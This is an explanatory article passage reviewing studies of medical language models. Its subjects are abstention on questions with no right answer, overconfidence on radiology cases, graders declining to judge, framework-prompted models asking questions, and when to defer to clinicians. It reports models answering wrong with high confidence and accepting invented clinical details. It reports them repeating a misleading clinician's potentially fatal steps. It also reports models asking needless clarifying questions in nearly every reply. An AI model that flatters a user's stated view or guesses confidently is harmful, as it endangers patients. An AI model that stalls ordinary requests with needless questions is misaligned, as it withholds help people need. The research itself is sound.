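The three phrases don't mean the same thing. "None of the above" is a claim about medicine, and a model that can identify the listed options as wrong is right to make it. "I don't know" is abstention in the ordinary sense. It may be inaccurate for a model that has ruled out every option, but that doesn't justify choosing a wrong one, as GPT-5.2 did in about three-quarters of those cases.

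The researchers then offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together. They told the models to choose the first if they could confidently rule out the other options and the second if they weren't sure. These are the averages for all 17 models:

| Questions | Wrong option | "None of the above" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 63% | 29% | 8% |
| MedQA | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| JAMA cases | 71% | 24% | 5% |

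The average model was wrong on more than 60% of the JAMA cases, which is worse than chance, since three of the five options were wrong. GPT-5.2's answer was "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases on all three sets.

Guo and colleagues also found that just adding "I don't know" to the list could increase wrong answers, though the effect was inconsistent. When GPT-5.2 answered directly, wrong answers rose by 3 points on the JAMA cases and fell by 2 on MedQA. When it reasoned first, they fell on the JAMA cases and rose on MedQA. It answered only 400 questions from each set, so the smaller changes could be chance.

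Some of the "wrong" answers may also be defensible. If the best next step is a biopsy and someone deletes it from the answer options, a scan may be a sensible second choice. Guo and colleagues did not examine how close the remaining options were to the right one, and they did not give the altered questions to doctors.

### Whether larger models are less humble

Guo and colleagues define a model's "humility deficit" as

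accuracy when the right answer is present − abstention rate when it is absent.

A model that gets 80% of the original questions right and abstains on 50% of the altered ones has a deficit of 30 percentage points. The deficit grew with model size in the Gemma 3 and Llama families, and the paper describes this as the reverse of the usual pattern, where larger models do better.

That description is a little too strong. A model that guesses at random has a deficit of zero, because it picks the right answer and the abstention option equally often. The smallest models were close to this. Accuracy rises with model size, so the deficit can widen even if larger models abstain as often as small ones, or slightly more often. According to the paper's discussion, GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate, but on the JAMA cases it chose "None of the above" more often than GPT-4o or any Gemma model. The discussion's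 claim fits GPT-5.2's use of "I don't know" better.

Asking models to reason step by step raised their use of "None of the above" by 2.4 to 8.5 points on average, depending on the question set. It barely changed average accuracy on the original questions, though GPT-5.2's fell by 10 to 13 points. Guo and colleagues say preference training makes models less likely to abstain. That would fit the evidence on reward models, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

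Griot and colleagues (2025) found similar results with an earlier benchmark, MetaMedQA, in *Large language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*. They tested twelve models on medical questions, including some with no correct option and some that nobody could answer. The models often answered confidently even when the correct option was missing.

### Invented details in a patient's history

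A doctor's question can also contain a mistake. Omar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 300 vignettes, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Six models accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it between 50% and 82% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt.

Instructing the models to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty lowered the average rate at which they elaborated on invented details from 66% to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The study included no doctors, and some might not have questioned an unfamiliar test name either.

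### Doctors and models as graders

The first direct comparison comes from *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026). Five language models each answered 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Ten doctors and nine models then graded the answers as correct or incorrect, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. Every grader saw a reference answer.

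The doctors rated how hard each question was. The median doctor abstained on 2.68% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.74% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on no more than 0.51% of all answers.

| Grader | Abstained, easiest questions | Abstained, hardest questions | Agreement with doctors' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2.68% | 13.74% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 87.8% |
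| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.08% | 1.38% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.86% | 3.62% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.26% | 7.50% | 69.2% |

The last column excludes abstentions and covers the 200 questions that all ten doctors graded. For each doctor, it gives the average agreement with the other nine. Gemini 3 Flash graded every answer and agreed with the majority nearly as often as a typical doctor did on the answers that doctor felt able to judge. The two models that abstained most were also the worst graders, and one of them abstained more on easy questions than on hard ones.

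Never abstaining may have been the right policy for a good grader. With only two possible grades, the more likely one always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a well-calibrated grader never gains by abstaining when the error penalty is 1. At a penalty of 3, a grader should answer only when it is at least 75% confident, and Gemini probably should have abstained on some answers. Nobody told the doctors or the models the penalty, so each had to decide how much an error would matter.

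The prompt may also have discouraged the models from abstaining. It matched the doctors' instructions except for an opening statement that the model was medically knowledgeable and experienced in grading exam questions. It then instructed the model to abstain only if it lacked medical expertise. A model that accepts the opening statement and follows this instruction has little reason to abstain.

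The doctors' pattern partly reflects how difficulty was measured, because a doctor who can't judge an answer is likely to rate its question as hard. The doctors also agreed little on which questions were hard, and their caution varied widely. On the hardest questions, abstention rates for the middle half of them ranged from about 7% to 41%. There were only ten doctors, so a different panel could have given quite different figures.

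Grading an answer against a reference is also much easier than making a diagnosis. Philipp and colleagues tested mostly small, fast models in February and March 2026, at their lowest available reasoning settings. The study gives good evidence that doctors and these models used the same option differently, but it can't show whether a leading model would be as reluctant to decline a real case.

### Reading difficult scans

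Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) comes closer to clinical work. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released the test in September 2025. It consists of 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and is scored by accuracy. GPT-5 got 30% right. In November, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% right, compared with 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists.

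The second version, from 2026, has 200 cases and lets both models and radiologists say "I don't know". Each answer must include a confidence rating from 0 to 4. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a right answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

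The maximum works out at 10 points per case. Someone who answered every case with full confidence would need to get about 75% right to match the radiologists and 69% to match Claude. Abstaining on likely errors is another way to reach those scores. A model that answers every case with full confidence and gets 60% right scores 400. If it declined half of the cases it would have got wrong, it would score 800 and beat Claude.

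The CRASH Lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases, especially the open-weight models (which anyone can download) and those trained for medicine. These tried nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model, almost level with the radiologists, but Claude had the best score of the models once confidence counted. The radiologists' lead therefore seems to come partly from knowing when they might be wrong.

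The scoring rewards exaggeration if it adds a person's stated confidence to their score when they are right and subtracts it when they are wrong. Anyone more than 50% sure would score best on average by claiming full confidence, and anyone less sure would score best by abstaining. A radiologist who was 70% sure and said so would score lower on average than one who was equally sure but exaggerated. The squared-error reward that Damani and colleagues used in training avoids this problem.

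These results may already be out of date, because the Gemini 4 models guess far less than Gemini 3 Pro did on AA-Omniscience's factual questions. If this carries over to scans, a similar model could score much higher on RadLE without recognizing any more diseases. The cases are also unusually hard. Both direct comparisons gave everyone an explicit option to decline, which a radiologist with a patient waiting or a chatbot with a worried user does not have.

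### An exam where abstaining doesn't pay

Even a badly overconfident model can be right to answer. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four open models on eight years of the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialty training. The models' average confidence was between 91% and 99%, but they answered only 62% to 76% of questions correctly. When a model's confidence was below 90%, its accuracy was usually below 50%.

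Even so, no model in the study would have scored higher by abstaining below a certain confidence level. The Spanish exam deducts a third of a point for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being correct is above 25%, and even most of the models' doubtful answers evidently met that threshold. With a penalty of one point, the threshold would be 50%, and the models should have withheld most answers given with less than 90% confidence.

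MedGemma, a medically trained version of Gemma, was slightly less overconfident than the original but 2.3 percentage points less accurate. Its better calibration did not raise its score on this exam, and its lower accuracy reduced the score by about 3 points per hundred questions. A hospital that penalized errors more heavily might prefer MedGemma, provided its confidence were reliable enough to show which answers to withhold.

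### How readers respond to a model's reasons

When a doctor uses a model, the model's error does harm only if the doctor acts on it. In a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, Jiyoung Song and colleagues had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases before and after seeing a model's suggestion and its reasons. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that the suggestions came in two versions. GPT-5 worked from descriptions written by radiologists and was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o worked from the images and was right 27% of the time. Both the model and the input differed, so the gap doesn't show how much the descriptions helped.

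A better-written rationale made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). An odds ratio of 1.71 would raise a 30% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion to about 42%. In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumor, but the model argued well for a cancer called synovial sarcoma, and four of five readers accepted it. In another, three of five readers began with the wrong diagnosis, but all five gave the right one, a fungal infection, after seeing the model's reasons.

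Expert readers were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). Less expert readers, who most need help, are therefore the least protected against a persuasive error, and they would gain the most from a model that declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong. Readers also handled suggestions better when the model was more confident, so its confidence carried some useful information.

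### How clinicians sway a model

Doctors also influence models. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 8 models at various reasoning settings, 21 versions in all, on 61 published cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each version listed possible diagnoses first on its own and then after seeing a clinician's list. The researchers told it to carry out its own analysis both times.

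When the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, though some may have copied it. When the clinician's list left it out, models included it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points without reasoning and by 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings.

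Models also repeated dangerous advice from the misleading clinician. Expert raters had classed the clinician's proposed next steps by how much harm they could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could kill a patient, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its high setting, repeated 11%. Keeping only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of 20 runs cut the average rate for these potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. This method requires many more calls to the model than the two-answer check on SimpleQA.

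Having the clinician express doubt was one of the most effective remedies. When the clinician's uncertainty was explicit in the prompt, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input. A doctor who sounds surer than the evidence allows can therefore get worse advice from a model, as well as mislead colleagues. Doctors who want a second opinion would probably do better to ask the model before giving it their own view, because they learn little about whether their diagnosis is right if the model just repeats it.

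Verbal hedges can also mislead the reader. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports*, radiologists tend to be overconfident when they write "very likely" and underconfident when they write "possibly". A model that takes these words literally will give too much weight to findings marked "very likely" and too little to those marked "possibly".

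### Making a model ask

BODHI, the design from Celi's group, asks a model to rate its certainty before advising. Critical Data's *BODHI Framework* describes how the response depends on the model's confidence and the complexity of the case. When confidence is high, the model proceeds in a simple case and keeps alternatives in view in a complex one. When confidence is low, it asks for clarification in a simple case and escalates to a human expert in a complex one. BODHI's designers want the idea, laid out in the January 2026 paper *Beyond overconfidence*, to apply to clinicians as well as software.

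Arslan and colleagues published their test of BODHI in BMJ Health & Care Informatics in March 2026. They used prompts to apply it to two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, on 200 vignettes from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations.

| Model | Asked a suitable question, before | Asked a suitable question, with BODHI | Change in overall quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
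| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.8% | 97.3% | +16.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 73.5% | +2.2 points |

GPT-4.1-mini also hedged much more. The change in behavior is very large for a method that needs no retraining, and it supports the earlier evidence that models can often hold back when something prompts them to. But asking more questions does not by itself make a model much more useful. GPT-4o-mini went from never asking to asking in nearly three-quarters of its replies, and the quality of those replies hardly improved.

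HealthBench's scoring also gives credit for seeking missing context, which favors a system designed to do so. Many of its hard cases lack information, so asking a question in nearly every reply may be appropriate there. But a nurse who asks for the usual adult dose of paracetamol needs an answer. A fair test of BODHI would include many requests like this one and count how often BODHI asked for information it didn't need.

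Maximin Lange, one of BODHI's designers, told Managed Healthcare Executive (*Overcoming the overconfidence problem*, 2026) that it is still a research framework, tested only on vignettes. The article also reports a study published in April 2026, in which Marc Succi and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 vignettes. The models were much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities open while information was incomplete, which is when a well-chosen question would help most.

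### When to hand a case over

A low chance of being right is not enough reason for a model to defer, because the clinician also has to be likelier to get it right. Let p be the model's chance of being right, h the clinician's, L the error penalty, and d the cost of the handover in time and delay. Deferring scores better than answering when

(h − p) × (1 + L) > d.

If a wrong answer loses 3 points and a handover loses 0.4, the model should defer only when the clinician is more than 10 percentage points more likely to be right. Deferring can therefore be better even when the model is fairly sure. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a model that is 90% likely to be right should pass the case to a specialist who is 99% likely to be right, unless the handover loses more than 0.9 points. Answering can also be better when the model is quite unsure, if the only clinician available would do no better.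 The general internists in Meyer's study got nearly all the harder vignettes wrong, so a model that handed them such cases would often only have added a delay.

Language models sometimes outperform clinicians at diagnostic reasoning. In a trial in Pakistan, described by Managed Healthcare Executive, 58 doctors worked through six vignettes, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for the others. The model alone scored higher than either group, but doctors using it beat the model alone in about a third of the cases. Always deferring to the doctor would therefore give up much of the model's advantage, though the doctor's judgment would still help in some cases where the model would otherwise be followed.

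The CRASH Lab tries to measure this skill directly with a handover index, which combines how reliable a model's own answers are, how many cases it handles alone, and how well it passes uncertain ones to a specialist. Counting the cases handled alone makes sense, because otherwise a model could get a perfect record by sending every scan to a radiologist. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on the index, although Claude Fable 5 led on the main score.

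Too many deferrals also wear out the people who receive them. Suppose a ward team puts 50 questions a day to a model that responds with a question 97% of the time, and the team takes two minutes to answer each one. The team then spends more than an hour and a half a day answering the model. If most of the model's questions are unnecessary, staff will start to skip them, including the one about the missing potassium result. Hospitals have had this trouble with prescribing software, whose drug warnings are so frequent that doctors often dismiss them unread.

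A handover also depends on the clinician still having the skill to manage the case. The Decoder reports a 2025 Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. Other changes at the clinics might explain some of the drop. But if a model handles the routine cases and defers only the difficult ones, clinicians will have less practice when those cases reach them.
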